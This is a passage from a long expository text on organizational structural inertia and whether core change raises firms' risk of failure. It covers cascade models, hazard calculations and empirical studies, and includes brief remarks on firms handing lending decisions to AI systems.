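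Looser coupling prevents more violations in a deep organization than in a shallow one. If *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the expected violations among regional offices halve, from 6 to 3, but those among branches fall by three quarters, from 9 to 2.25. The total time spent resolving violations after a change at head office falls from 30 unit-months to 10.5.

A unit's centrality also depends on how the units are connected. With three units and *p* at 0.5, a top unit that directly constrains the other two has a centrality of 1. If the three form a chain, the top unit's centrality is 0.75, because the last unit has to adjust only if the middle one does. Hannan and colleagues state at one point that the top unit is more central in the chain, but their formulas give the opposite result whenever *p* is below 1.

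If the top unit constrains both of the others and the middle unit also constrains the last, the centrality of the top unit is 1.25. The last unit now answers to two superiors, and if it receives a second demand before it has dealt with the first, the model adds the two expected durations. Reorganization should therefore be especially slow in organizations that give people two bosses.

### From reorganization to failure

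People who are busy reorganizing neglect the work that brings in money. Before Hewlett-Packard spun off Agilent Technologies, its chief executive warned the units involved to "keep the plane flying." The phrase recalls early pilots who crashed because they became absorbed in a cockpit warning light and forgot to fly the aircraft.

In the model, opportunities arrive at a steady rate, and a unit is more likely to miss one while it is reorganizing. Suppose the 49-unit lender receives 98 good loan applications a month, or two per unit. A unit normally loses 10% of them to competitors, but loses 40% while reorganizing. If a change at head office leads to 30 unit-months of reorganizing, the lender loses 30 × 2 × 0.3 = 18 loans on top of the about 39 it would have lost anyway over the four months of the cascade.

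Hannan and colleagues also assume that an organization that misses more opportunities can expect its resources to grow more slowly, and that an organization with fewer resources has a higher hazard of failure. They then derive their main theorem, that a change in architecture raises the hazard more when the product of intricacy and viscosity is larger. A firm with twice the intricacy of its rival can offset this by adjusting twice as fast. The comparison holds for two organizations in the same population that start with equal resources and make no further changes of their own until both cascades have ended.

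They also derived that an organization's hazard of failure rises while it reorganizes, which Hannan and Freeman had assumed in 1984. But the theorems give only the direction of these effects. Lost loans might raise a lender's risk of failure a lot or hardly at all, depending on its cash reserves.

General Motors looks like a counterexample, since it went through a long cascade of changes and came to dominate its industry. Sloan attributed this partly to mistakes by Ford and other competitors. Hannan and colleagues think it plausible that the main competitors were all suffering from their own reorganizations while the car market expanded. They present no data on those reorganizations, so this remains a conjecture, and a similar conjecture could explain away almost any firm that survived a major change.

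Unlike the list, the cascade model explains why some changes are dangerous, but it is much harder to apply. A researcher can often learn from trade directories that a firm has entered a new market, but to calculate the firm's intricacy, they would need to know which units constrain which others, how often a change in one disturbs another, and how long repairs take. The typical study covers a whole population and records one type of change but not the adjustments that follow.

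### Long-standing features

*Age-Related Structural Inertia* measures a change by the number of features whose values differ afterwards, without treating any of them as core. A new goal therefore counts the same as a new expense form, a simplification the paper acknowledges is somewhat restrictive.

The paper also offers a reason why some features resist change more than others. People grow attached to arrangements they have lived with, partly because they like what is familiar and partly because they have become good at working that way. A member's exposure to a feature depends on whichever is shorter, the member's time in the organization or the feature's time in its present form. Someone with ten years' service has had only three years to get used to a three-year-old rule. Average exposure rises as the organization ages, even if some members leave every year, and resistance rises with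 it. A trivial procedure that has stood for thirty years might therefore be harder to change than a marketing strategy adopted last spring.

### Who decides, a person or a machine?

If the lender lets an AI system approve the loans that its credit officers used to approve, it changes two of the four core features on the 1984 list. It changes the form of authority, because the officers lose the power to decide, and alters their exchange with the firm, which had hired them for their judgment. It also changes the core technology, which Hannan and Freeman located partly in infrastructure and members' skills.

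Many uses of AI change an organization's technology but not its form of authority. This is the case when a system scores credit applications but officers still make the decisions. Replacing one credit officer with another changes neither the technology nor the form of authority, which is presumably why Singh, House and Tucker could treat a new chief executive as a peripheral change.

People could also dispute what a form of authority is. Hannan and colleagues mention bureaucratic, professional and charismatic authority. Bureaucratic authority rests on rules, so if the officers were only applying a written scorecard, one could argue that software applying the same scorecard leaves the lender as bureaucratic as before. The argument is weaker where the machine replaces professional judgment, such as a doctor's, or where nobody can state the rule the machine follows.

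*Age-Related Structural Inertia* would count the handover of decisions as one changed feature, or as several if the researcher recorded each kind of decision separately. Resistance would depend on how long the staff had worked under human approval, so a lender founded last year should meet less resistance than one founded a century ago.

Under the cascade model, the difficulty of handing a decision to an AI system depends on where in the firm the decision is made. If head office lets an AI system set credit policy, the expected disruption is 30 unit-months, assuming the handover disturbs the regional offices as often as the earlier change did. It might disturb them less if the system's instructions look just like the old ones, or more if regional rules require a named officer to explain every refusal. If a branch lets an AI system approve small loans, and no other unit depends on how the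 branch does this, the expected disruption is zero.

All 36 branches could hand over their lending decisions in this way, one after another, without setting off a cascade. The 1984 list would class each handover as a core change and predict a higher risk of failure. The cascade model predicts no added risk from reorganization, even though machines would by then be making most of the lender's everyday decisions.

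## Why would changing a core feature raise the risk of failure?

In the 1984 theory, changing a core feature raises the risk of failure even when the new arrangement is better. Hannan and Freeman reached this conclusion by adding six assumptions to their earlier four.

- Assumption 5: within each class of organizations, inertia increases with size.
- Assumption 6: attempting to reorganize lowers the reliability of performance.
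- Theorem 4: attempts to reorganize therefore raise death rates.
- Assumption 7: death rates decrease with size.
- Assumption 8: reorganizing brings back the liability of newness.
- Assumption 9: the death rate of organizations attempting a change rises with the duration of the attempt.
- Assumption 10: complexity lengthens the expected duration of a reorganization.
- Theorem 5: complexity therefore raises the risk of death from reorganizing.

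### Why reorganizing makes a firm less reliable

Theorem 4 combines Assumption 6 with Assumption 1, that selection favors reliable organizations. Suppose a hospital moves the power to admit patients from its senior doctors to a central office. Staff who knew whom to call now have to find out, and for a few months some patients get a bed within the hour while others wait all night. The average wait may be no longer than before, but waits vary more, and the managers who would normally deal with complaints are busy with the reorganization.

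The theorem applies to attempted changes, so it also covers a hospital that gives up halfway and restores the old system, taking the risk without gaining anything. Because the theorem depends on Assumption 1, the risk should be smaller where audiences tolerate a few months of poor performance.

An organization that changes its core has to learn new roles and win over outsiders again, much as a new one does. In Assumption 8, Hannan and Freeman argued that this raises its risk of failure back toward that of a new organization.

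How close a reorganized firm comes to a new firm's risk of failure probably depends on what the change destroys. Yang and Aldrich divide the work of founding a firm into raising resources, developing routines and establishing boundaries, meaning internal coherence and a consistent identity to outsiders. A reorganized firm has lost many of its routines, but it normally still has its bank account, its legal form and its place in the trade association. Its staff also know one another, and Yang and Aldrich expected founders who had already worked together to develop routines more easily. A full return to a new firm's risk therefore seems to be the worst case rather than the usual one.

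### Duration, complexity and size

A long reorganization is more dangerous than a short one partly because the firm spends more time at risk. If reorganizing adds a constant 0.10 a year to the hazard, it causes about 10% of firms to fail within one year and 33% within four. Assumption 9 is the stronger claim that the death rate itself rises as the reorganization continues. If the added hazard is 0.10 in the first year and grows by 0.10 each year, the reorganization causes about 63% of firms to fail within four years.

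Hannan and Freeman thought that complex organizations take longer to reorganize, and much the same result later followed from the cascade model. Hannan and colleagues noted that their model leaves out politics, the moral standing of existing arrangements and slow learning from feedback, which also delay change. A firm with few interdependent units could therefore still have a long and dangerous reorganization if its staff fought over it.

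Hannan and Freeman described organizational change as movement among four states: the old structure, reorganization, the new structure and death. A firm in the old structure may stay there, die, or start to reorganize, and a reorganizing firm may reach the new structure or die on the way. Each transition has its own rate. A researcher who observes only the firms that reached the new structure will underestimate the risk of change, because the sample leaves out firms that died while reorganizing.

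Small firms are less inert than large ones, so they start more reorganizations, but they have fewer resources and are more likely to die during one. Suppose that in a given year 20 of every 100 small firms start to reorganize and 40% of those survive, while 10 of every 100 large firms start and 80% survive. Eight of every 100 firms of each size then reach a new structure. A slight change in any of these numbers would make successful change more common at one size, and the 1984 assumptions do not specify them, so the net effect of size on successful change is undetermined.

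Large firms may not survive reorganization better than small ones. In *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches* (2003), a study of American carmakers from 1885 to 1981, Dobrev, Kim and Carroll expected large firms to fare worse. They reasoned that large firms have denser and more complicated structures, so a shift in market position should force more adjustments elsewhere in the firm.

### A worked example of the reset clock

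The actuary Benjamin Gompertz described human mortality in the nineteenth century as an exponential function of age. For organizations ecologists make the exponent negative, so that the hazard falls toward zero as a firm gets older. William Makeham, another actuary, added a constant for deaths that have nothing to do with age, which gives the Makeham form:

hazard = *a* + *b* · exp(−*g* · age)

Here *a* is the hazard that remains at any age, *b* is the extra hazard at founding, and *g* is the speed at which the extra hazard fades. The values below are illustrative and do not come from data: *a* = 0.02, *b* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.3 per year. A new firm then has a hazard of 0.12 a year. The extra part halves every 2.3 years, and by the age of 15 the firm's hazard is about 0.021. (Under the Gompertz form, which has no constant, the same *b* and *g* would imply that 72% of new firms never fail.)

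To find the chance of surviving a period, add up the hazard over the period and take the exponential of minus the total. For a firm that starts at age *s* and has to last *T* years, the total is

*aT* + (*b*/*g*) · [exp(−*gs*) − exp(−*g*(*s* + *T*))]

The 15-year-old firm's total hazard over five years is 0.10 + 0.003, which gives a survival chance of about 90%. If the firm changes a core feature and its clock returns to zero, the total rises to 0.10 + 0.26 and the chance drops to about 70%.

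The new structure may also suit the market better, which in this model means a lower *a*. The table compares three cases. Its last column gives the time until a firm that changed is as likely to have survived as it would have been without the change.

| Case | *a*, old structure | *a*, new structure | Five-year survival without change | Five-year survival with change | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
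| New structure is no better | 0.02 | 0.02 | 90% | 70% | never |
| New structure is slightly better | 0.02 | 0.01 | 90% | 73% | about 33 years |
| Environment has turned against the old structure | 0.10 | 0.02 | 60% | 70% | about a year and a half |

The reset adds about 0.33 to this firm's cumulative hazard, spread over the years it needs to grow old again. A new structure that lowers *a* by 0.01 reduces cumulative hazard by 0.01 each year, so it takes 33 years to offset the increase. The firm's yearly hazard drops below that of the old structure in less than eight years, but by then the firm has already been exposed to most of the extra risk. When the environment has become unfavorable to the old structure, the change reduces cumulative hazard by 0.08 each year, and this reduction catches up with the added hazard before most of the 0.33 has accumulated.

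A full reset reduces a younger firm's chance of survival by less. With the original values, a two-year-old firm has about a 78% chance of surviving five years, and a full reset lowers it to the same 70%. A partial reset also does less harm. If the change takes the 15-year-old firm back only to the age of three, its five-year survival chance is about 81%.

The calculation assumes that hazards fall with age. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, in *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, note that researchers have also documented a liability of adolescence and a liability of obsolescence, in which the hazard rises in old age. If adolescence is the right pattern, a reorganized firm might face little risk at first, while its new money lasts. If old firms fail because they have become obsolete, a reorganization that returns them to the hazard of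 a young firm could make them safer.

### Process effects and content effects

The worked example combines two effects that Barnett and Carroll separated in 1995. The process effect is how going through a change affects survival, whatever the change is. In the example, this is the reset clock. The content effect is how having the new feature instead of the old one affects survival, which in the example is the difference in *a*. Theorem 4 concerns only the process effect, so a firm that changed successfully and prospered does not refute it.

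If a lender lets an AI system approve its loans, the content effect depends on whether the system does the work better than the credit officers did. The process effect comes from the upheaval of switching, which the lender would face again if it later gave the decisions back to people. The process effect therefore makes it risky to leave whichever arrangement a firm already has, so it favors human control only while people are in control.

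The two effects are hard to measure separately. Dobrev and colleagues complained that researchers often treat content effects as mere control variables and neglect what prompted the change. If many firms fail after moving into a market that turns out to be crowded, a careless researcher may attribute the failures to the upheaval of moving when the crowding caused them. Researchers also cannot assume that managers saw which markets were attractive, since this is often obvious only in retrospect.

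Managers may also repeat a change because they know how to make it. Dobrev and colleagues expected this tendency to be clearest in stable markets, where firms without experience of change would stay as they were. A firm that had successfully shifted its position before would be more likely to shift again, even without a reason to do so in the market. It would then be exposed to the process effect of a change whose content was of no use to it.

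How long the process effect lasts is also uncertain. In the Makeham calculation, it is largest just after the change and then fades over years. Dobrev and colleagues instead describe earlier studies as suggesting that the harm lasts as long as the transformation. *Resetting the Clock* (1993) supports an effect that starts high and fades, and reports an immediate rise in the hazard of failure when Finnish newspapers changed.

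Firms in trouble have the strongest reasons to change but the fewest resources to sustain them while they do it. March wrote in 1981 that organizations facing bad times take greater and greater risks, which can improve their chances of survival while reducing their life expectancy. He added that if they fail anyway, their efforts to survive will have sped up the failure.

A reorganization can improve a firm's chance of surviving to a given date while shortening its expected life. Suppose a declining firm is certain to close in six years without changes. A drastic reorganization has a 20% chance of keeping it open for twelve years and an 80% chance of closing it in two. The chance that the firm is still open after ten years rises from zero to 20%, but its expected life falls from six years to four. Managers who care only about whether the firm is still open in ten years would be right to reorganize,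 even though they would have an 80% chance of closing it four years early.

### Why older firms change more slowly

Hannan and Freeman's selection argument explains why an old group of firms contains many inert ones, even if no single firm becomes more inert. *Age-Related Structural Inertia* offers a theory of how inertia grows inside one firm. It measures the speed of change by the number of features an organization changes in one period.

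The theory distinguishes an organization's actual speed of change from its potential speed, which is the greatest number of features it could change in a given period. A firm has age-related inertia if its potential speed declines as it ages. For example, a firm with 40 features might be able to alter eight of them in its second year but only three in its twentieth. It might choose to alter none in either year, so a researcher who observes no change cannot tell whether the firm is inert or has chosen not to change. The main theorem therefore applies to firms that always use the same fraction of their potential speed.

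Members resist changing familiar features, so those features last longer and resistance to changing them grows. Staff turnover limits this feedback loop. Average tenure settles at about nine years if a random 10% of members leave each year, but at about one year if half leave, which gives few members time to grow attached to existing features.

According to another theorem, a firm that uses less of its potential speed than usual for a single period will have a lower potential speed in every later period than an otherwise identical firm that did not slow down. The paper suggests that a firm that wants to stay adaptable should keep changing some features even when the changes do not improve its performance.

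The patent test used 440 yearly observations of 61 biotechnology firms. Each patent was placed in a space of 2,458 technical subclasses according to the earlier patents it cited, and a firm's speed was the distance its whole portfolio moved in a year. When each firm is compared only with itself at other ages, the estimates imply that speed fell by about 5.4 units between the ages of five and fifteen, where one unit is a difference of one subclass. When different firms are compared within the same year, the fall is about 1.7 units.

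Part of this decline may come from how speed is measured, because the average includes all of a firm's patents, even old ones, which have not moved. One new patent six subclasses away from anything the firm already held gives a speed of 2 in a portfolio of three, but only 0.2 in a portfolio of thirty. The analysis adjusts for the number of patents, and other ways of computing speed gave the same main result. The slowdown is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

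*Age-Related Structural Inertia* also suggests a more exact version of the reset clock, which would measure members' total experience of the firm's present architecture instead of the firm's calendar age. Replacing every member or every feature would set this clock to zero, and a smaller change would set it back part of the way. A reset makes further change easier because nobody is yet attached to the new arrangements.

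Assumption 8 implies that the firm would also perform worse after a reset, but the theory does not settle whether it would. If it does, a firm that keeps changing to stay adaptable becomes less reliable. Making small changes may not help a firm change its core either. The paper cites evidence from Barnett and Pontikes that firms with a history of refining what they already do are particularly poor at core changes.

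## Do organizations that change fail more often?

Theorem 4 predicts that organizations trying to change a core feature fail at a higher rate than similar organizations that don't. Researchers have tested this on newspapers, carmakers, charities, savings and loan associations, airlines and colleges, and their results conflict.

These tests concern the death of organizations, which is different from the failure of a change program. Managers often hear that 60–70% of change efforts fail. *Clinical Organizational Science*, a 2026 article on structural intervention in organizations, notes that researchers have questioned the measurements behind this figure. Even if the figure is right, it counts efforts that missed their aims, and a firm can abandon a reorganization and stay in business for decades.

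### How the tests work

Comparing firms that changed at some point with firms that never did makes change look much safer than it is. Suppose that 20% of firms fail every year, whatever they do. Of 1,000 new firms, 640 survive the first two years, and half of those then make a change that does not affect their risk of failure. Three years later, 164 of the 320 firms that changed are still operating, or 51%. Only 164 of the other 680 are still operating, or 24%, because 360 of them failed before they had a chance to change.

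Researchers avoid this error by dividing each firm's life into short periods, often a year long, and testing whether the hazard of failure is higher in the periods after a change. They adjust for age, size and other things they can measure. The result is usually a multiplier. If it is 1.7, a firm with a 10% yearly hazard has a 17% hazard after changing.

The main studies are listed here by result, starting with the most favorable to the theory.

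| Study | Organizations | Change | Link with failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993) | 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years | Changes to the newspaper organization | Hazard rises at once, then declines |
| Dobrev and colleagues | 2,197 US carmakers, 1885–1981 | Shift in the range of engine power | Depends on size, with a multiplier of up to 1.7 |
| Singh, House and Tucker (1986) | Voluntary organizations in Toronto | Four core changes and one peripheral | Two core changes raise failure |
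| Haveman (1992) | 313 California savings and loans, 1977–1987 | Eight kinds of diversification | Three kinds lower failure |
| Kelly and Amburgey | 136 US airlines, 1962–1985 | Product range and diversification | None detected |
| Zajac and Kraatz | US liberal arts colleges | Adding vocational programs | No harm found |

### Newspapers and carmakers

*Resetting the Clock*, a study of Finnish newspapers, gives the theory its clearest support. A newspaper's risk of failure jumped after a change and then declined. Changing also made a newspaper more likely to make the same type of change again, but this effect faded too.

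Together, the two effects can produce a dangerous run of changes. Suppose each change adds 10 percentage points to a newspaper's yearly hazard of failure, and this increase halves every year. Two years after a single change, the hazard is only 2.5 points higher. If the newspaper changes again one year and two years later, its hazard just after the third change is 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 points higher.

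Whether the added risk of failure fades after a change helps show why changed organizations fail. If upheaval is the cause, the risk should disappear once people have learned their new roles, but if the organization has moved to a worse position, the risk should last as long as it stays there. Dobrev and colleagues note that several studies, including Minkoff's work on women's and racial minority organizations, found no decline in the risk over time after a change, and conclude that some of these failures may come from choosing the wrong position.

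For their own study, Dobrev and colleagues took the histories of American carmakers mainly from a multivolume catalog of every known make. Most of the firms were tiny, and in about two thirds of the yearly records the firm made 50 cars or fewer. For each year, the researchers recorded the range of horsepower across a firm's models and counted a change if the midpoint of that range had moved.

Across all firms, these changes had no statistically significant effect on failure, though the estimated risk was slightly lower after a change. Dobrev and colleagues found an effect only when they allowed it to vary with the firm's size and the breadth of its range. The table applies their published coefficients to firms of four sizes.

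| Cars made in a year | Multiplier, firm with a single engine size | Multiplier, firm whose engines span 67 horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2,600 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1.0 | 0.6 |

For a workshop that built one car a year, change went with a lower risk of failure, about 0.7 times the risk without change. The risk associated with change was greatest for medium-sized specialists. Dobrev and colleagues had predicted that this risk would grow with size, except among the very largest firms, which they thought had enough money and market power to absorb the damage. They also expected firms with a broad product range to cope better, because such firms were used to moving resources between products.

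The study may not capture core change. Hannan and Freeman thought core changes were rare, but the carmakers changed position in 52% of the yearly records. Many of these shifts may have been ordinary updates to the next year's models. Dobrev and colleagues also found that a simple yes-or-no measure of change predicted failure better than the size of the shift. That is surprising if upheaval causes failure, because a larger shift should cause more upheaval.

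The carmakers' risk of failure did not detectably decline with time since their last change. But few of them went long enough without changing for a decline to show, so this is very weak evidence against the Finnish result.

### Toronto charities and California savings and loans

Singh, House and Tucker's study of voluntary organizations in Toronto gave mixed results. As Kelly and Amburgey summarize it, organizations that changed their service area or sponsor were more likely to fail, but those that changed their goals or structure were not. A new chief executive, which the researchers had classed as a peripheral change, was associated with a lower risk of failure.

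These results fit the distinction between core and periphery fairly well, but not Hannan and Freeman's ranking of core features. Stated goals come first in that ranking, so changing them should have been especially dangerous. One possible explanation is that a charity can rewrite its mission statement without altering its daily work, while a new sponsor may bring new money, reporting rules and expectations. Under the cascade model, the change of sponsor would also count as the larger change.

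Heather Haveman's 1992 study, *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, covers savings and loan associations, whose old business had become dangerous. They took short-term deposits and lent the money as long-term mortgages, often at fixed rates. When interest rates rose steeply in the late 1970s, many had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old loans. Changes in the law then let them enter other businesses.

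Haveman followed 313 associations in California from 1977 to 1987 and examined eight kinds of diversification. Six raised an association's net worth (its assets minus its debts), while investment in real estate lowered it. Three of the eight reduced the risk of failure.

Kelly and Amburgey, citing a 1990 draft of Haveman's study, reported almost the opposite of the published result. They wrote that three of the changes had "positive effects on the probability of failure" and that the other five were unrelated to it. The draft may have differed from the published paper, or they may have misread a positive effect on survival as a positive effect on failure. The published result should take precedence, and it does not support the claim that core change generally raises the risk of failure.

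It doesn't refute Theorem 4 either, because her results cannot separate the harm of the upheaval from the benefit of depending less on a failing business.

Only 40 of the associations failed during the study, an average of five failures for each kind of diversification. With so few failures, the study could easily have missed a real effect on survival, which may be why it found that more kinds of diversification affected net worth than survival. The study also ended early in the savings and loan crisis. Regulators closed hundreds of American associations over the next few years, so some strategies that looked safe in 1987 may have led to failure later.

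### Airlines and colleges

Kelly and Amburgey chose airlines because inertia theory ought to apply to them strongly. Passengers care a great deal about reliability, and airlines worked hard to provide it. Eastern Airlines guaranteed a seat to everyone who turned up for its shuttle service, and in June 1961 it put on an extra aircraft for a single passenger. The industry also had a strong reason to change in October 1978, when the US government stopped controlling which airlines could enter the market and what they could charge.

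Kelly and Amburgey recorded four kinds of core change. An airline could expand from one product to several, for example by adding freight to its passenger service, or cut back from several to one. Its parent company could diversify into other businesses or sell them. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the hazard of failure. Mergers with similar airlines, which Kelly and Amburgey treated as a peripheral change, had no significant effect either.

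But Kelly and Amburgey's failure to detect an effect does not show that there was none. Their study contained only 89 core changes and 62 failures, too few to rule out large effects. Firms sold off other businesses only ten times. If we read the coefficient for these sales as the effect of one sale, the best estimate is that it doubled the hazard of failure, with a 95% range from about 0.7 to 6 times. For diversification into other businesses, the best estimate is a 40% reduction in the hazard, but the range runs from a reduction of about three quarters to an increase of about 40%.

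Their method may also have hidden a temporary effect. They counted all the changes an airline had made up to a given date, so a change from ten years earlier counted as much as one from the previous month. Suppose a change triples the hazard for one year and then has no effect. Averaged over ten years, the multiplier is (3 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 1.2, which is too small to detect with 62 failures. Two years later, the same two researchers and Barnett studied the Finnish newspapers, allowed the effect to fade with time, and found a temporary effect.

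Kelly and Amburgey also acknowledged that they had missed some important changes. After 1978 many airlines replaced direct routes with networks built around a few hub airports, and some introduced separate pay scales for new staff. An airline could do both and still appear in the data as unchanged. If these changes made failure more likely, they would have raised the failure rate among airlines recorded as unchanged and made the recorded changes look safer than they were.

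Zajac and Kraatz studied American liberal arts colleges, many of which added vocational and professional programs. This is close to the change that Hannan and Freeman had used to illustrate an organization's core. The new programs harmed neither the colleges' enrollment nor their survival. Because the colleges added to their curriculum rather than replacing it, the change presumably took less from existing departments. Still, the result suggests that Hannan and Freeman overestimated how much support a college would lose by moving away from its traditional identity.

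### Do struggling firms choose to change?

Firms in trouble have more reason to reorganize and are more likely to fail whatever they do, so a higher failure rate after a change does not prove that the change was harmful. In some industries, though, healthy firms may change the most, because they can better afford to reorganize.

Either pattern can make change appear to affect failure when it doesn't. Suppose there are 200 weak firms, 20% of which fail in a year, and 800 healthy firms, 5% of which fail. Changing doesn't affect whether any of them fails.

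| Who changes | Failures among firms that changed | Failures among firms that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Half the weak firms and a tenth of the healthy ones | 24 of 180 (13%) | 56 of 820 (7%) |
| A tenth of the weak firms and half the healthy ones | 24 of 420 (6%) | 56 of 580 (10%) |

In the first case, change seems to double the risk of failure, a larger effect than any Dobrev and colleagues estimated. In the second, it seems to cut the risk by about 40%. Haveman's favorable results could therefore be partly due to healthier associations being better able to pay for diversification.

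Whether older organizations are more likely to change can depend on the industry. Kelly and Amburgey found that older airlines were less likely to make some of the changes they studied. But among 389 voluntary organizations and 756 day-care centers in Toronto, researchers found that the probability of core change rose with age.

Dobrev and colleagues tried to correct for this problem by estimating how likely each carmaker was to change position in a given year, based on its size, market position and earlier changes. They then added this estimate to their model of failure as a control. The effects of size and breadth stayed much the same, and the control was not statistically significant.

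That is some evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it is not conclusive. This kind of correction works best when something makes firms change without otherwise affecting their survival, and nearly every variable that Dobrev and colleagues used to predict change was also in their model of failure. They also had no data on profits, so a carmaker that launched a new model because it was running out of cash and desperate would look the same in their data as a profitable carmaker of the same size that launched one.

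The correction did weaken another finding. In the main analysis, each earlier change lowered a carmaker's hazard by about 3%, as if firms got better at changing with practice. After the correction, the estimate was no longer statistically significant. The same pattern could appear without any learning, because sturdy firms live longer and have time to make more changes.

Carmakers that had changed position more often were also more likely to do so again. A carmaker with 17 earlier changes was about twice as likely to change position as one with none when the market leaders' engine range was shifting, and more than four times as likely when it was stable. If this is the habit of repeating changes that Dobrev and colleagues had expected, some of the harm they attribute to upheaval may instead come from changes that were bad ideas.

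Other differences between organizations are harder to observe. Dobrev and colleagues cite a study by Miner, Amburgey and Stearns that found that Finnish newspapers affiliated with political parties were more likely to change. A party might also rescue a newspaper that was losing money. A researcher who did not know which newspapers had party backing would underestimate the risk of change for an independent newspaper.

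### Regression toward the mean

Studies that measure performance rather than survival have a related problem. A firm's results in any year depend partly on luck, so an exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a better one. If firms tend to change after bad years, their results will tend to improve even if the change did nothing. This effect, regression toward the mean, is central to Henrich Greve's 1999 study of radio stations.

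Suppose half of the variation in stations' audience shares in a given year is luck that does not carry over to the next. A station that falls two percentage points below the average will then, on average, recover one point the next year without doing anything. If it changes its format and the change reduces that recovery by half a point, its share still rises by half a point. Its managers would probably conclude that the new format worked. To detect the harm, a researcher would have to compare the station with others that had an equally bad year and kept their format.

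If struggling firms are the ones that change, comparing them with other firms exaggerates the harm done by change. Comparing them with their own past hides that harm, because unusually poor performance tends to improve anyway. Dobrev and colleagues list Greve's study among those that found that core change harms performance, at least temporarily. Greve accounted for regression toward the mean, so his result is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, although lower performance does not always lead to failure.

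### What counts as a failure

Researchers also have to decide which disappearances count as failures. A firm that disappears in a merger may have been bankrupt, or it may have been successful and sold for a high price. Kelly and Amburgey counted an airline as failed if another airline absorbed it, but they got the same results when they repeated the analysis without these cases.

Dobrev and colleagues stopped following a carmaker when it merged and did not count the merger as a failure. This assumes that the firm would otherwise have faced the same risk of failure as similar firms that carried on. If carmakers damaged by a change tended to find a buyer before they collapsed, the study would understate the harm from change.

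The researchers counted a carmaker as failed if it left for another industry. That is reasonable for studying who survives in the car market but awkward for a test of inertia theory, because a firm that gave up cars and prospered by making something else would have survived a very large core change and still been counted as a failure. For many short-lived firms, the sources did not give the reason for the exit, and the researchers counted these as failures too.

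Attempted changes are even harder to record. In 1938 Ford set out to build a smaller, lighter car for a new group of customers. It dropped the project after several years' work, when it found that the car would cost only $36 less to build than its regular model. Theorem 4 covers this attempt, but the carmaker data could not show it because the car never went on sale. A firm that collapsed while developing its new model would appear in the data as a failure without a change. Leaving out attempts that firms survived, like Ford's, makes change look more dangerous than it was, while leaving out fatal attempts makes it look safer.

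### Firms that died before the records begin

The airline histories start in June 1962, although the oldest airline in them dates from 1926. An airline that made a major change in 1940 and failed in 1942 would therefore be missing, while one that made the same change and survived to 1962 would be included without any record of the change. Because the early airlines in the study are all survivors, their histories provide little evidence of how dangerous change was when they were young.

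Kelly and Amburgey also had to leave out 42 of the industry's 178 airlines because they lacked data on size. Of the industry's 86 failures, 62 were among the 136 airlines they studied, so 57% of the omitted airlines failed (24 of 42), compared with 46% of those included. Kelly and Amburgey could not correct for this difference and advised readers to interpret their results with caution.

The carmaker study is much stronger in this respect. It begins in 1885, when the American industry was just starting, and is meant to include every firm that ever made a car.

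### Failure among firms that stayed the same

To judge whether change is dangerous, we also need to know how often unchanged firms fail. In *A classification of structural inertia*, Schwarz, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied companies listed on the Taiwanese stock exchange from 2000 to 2011. They classed a company as inert if its range of products and its share of foreign sales both changed more slowly than its industry's average. By this standard, 755 of 1,979 companies were inert.

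Of the inert companies, 238 (31.5%) failed, meaning that the exchange restricted or ended trading in their shares because of financial distress. Schwarz and colleagues divided the inert companies into four types by their spare resources and the maturity of their industry. The failure rate was 41.2% for the type they described as lacking the resources to change, and 11.5% for the type they described as having spare resources but deliberately keeping its structure.

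Inert firms vary a great deal in their risk of failure, but the explanation may be mostly financial. The study's measure of spare resources included the ratios of equity to debt and of current assets to current liabilities. Companies with low ratios are already close to financial distress, which the study defined as failure.

Schwarz and colleagues also examined 2003 to 2005, when the SARS epidemic damaged the Taiwanese economy. The yearly failure rate rose from 2.5% to 6.2% for the most vulnerable type and from 0.2% to 3.2% for the safest. They concluded that a sudden shock makes the types more alike. The ratio between the two rates did fall, from 12 to about 2, but the difference between them grew from 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

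The study cannot show whether inertia helps firms survive, because it gives no failure rates for the 1,224 firms that were not inert. One row of its results is labeled as the number of structurally active firms, but it contains the number of inert firms that survived. Inertia would look dangerous if the active firms had failed at a rate of 20%, but protective if they had failed at 50%.

### What the tests support

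Dobrev and colleagues, citing a review that Carroll and Hannan published in 2000, say that most studies find a higher risk of death after core change. Kelly and Amburgey thought their own results added to the doubts about that claim. The studies define core change differently and some are far more precise than others, so counting studies on each side does not resolve the disagreement. The Finnish and American carmaker studies deserve more weight than the airline study because they cover many more organizations over much longer periods.

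These results suggest that core change often brings a period of extra risk, which is greatest for medium-sized specialists, but that the benefit of moving to a better position can outweigh that risk. They are hard to reconcile with a universal penalty for core change. In the carmaker study, the penalty is absent for the smallest firms, the giants and many firms with broad ranges. The California associations gained from several kinds of change when their old business was in trouble.

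Even this limited claim lacks firm causal evidence, because none of these studies had anything close to random assignment of change. A law that forced firms above a certain size to reorganize would offer a better test, because researchers could compare firms just above and just below the threshold. Airline deregulation and the new savings and loan laws did not allow this comparison, since each affected its whole industry at once. But a forced reorganization might be more harmful than one that managers choose, so its effect might not apply to voluntary change.

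The evidence is thinnest on forms of authority, the core feature most relevant to human control. The carmaker study measured engines, the California study measured lines of business, and the airline study measured products and diversification. The Toronto study included changes of structure, which may sometimes have shifted authority, and found no added risk. The main exception is a study of Silicon Valley start-ups, which covered changes in how they selected and controlled employees. Applying the other studies' results to a firm that hands its decisions to AI requires assuming that a change of authority is about as disruptive as a change of product.

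If that assumption holds, the risk of changing protects human control only weakly. A medium-sized specialist might face a 70% higher hazard for a while, which would be a good reason to hesitate. But a very small or very large firm might face no penalty, and a firm whose old way of working was already failing could be safer if it changed.

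## How long do founders' choices about employment and control last?

Founders decide early how to hire people, keep them and control their work, and these decisions can outlast the conditions that made them sensible. Organization theorists call this imprinting. The idea comes from Stinchcombe's 1965 essay, although he did not use the word. He observed that organizations of one kind founded in the same period tend to resemble one another, even long afterwards.

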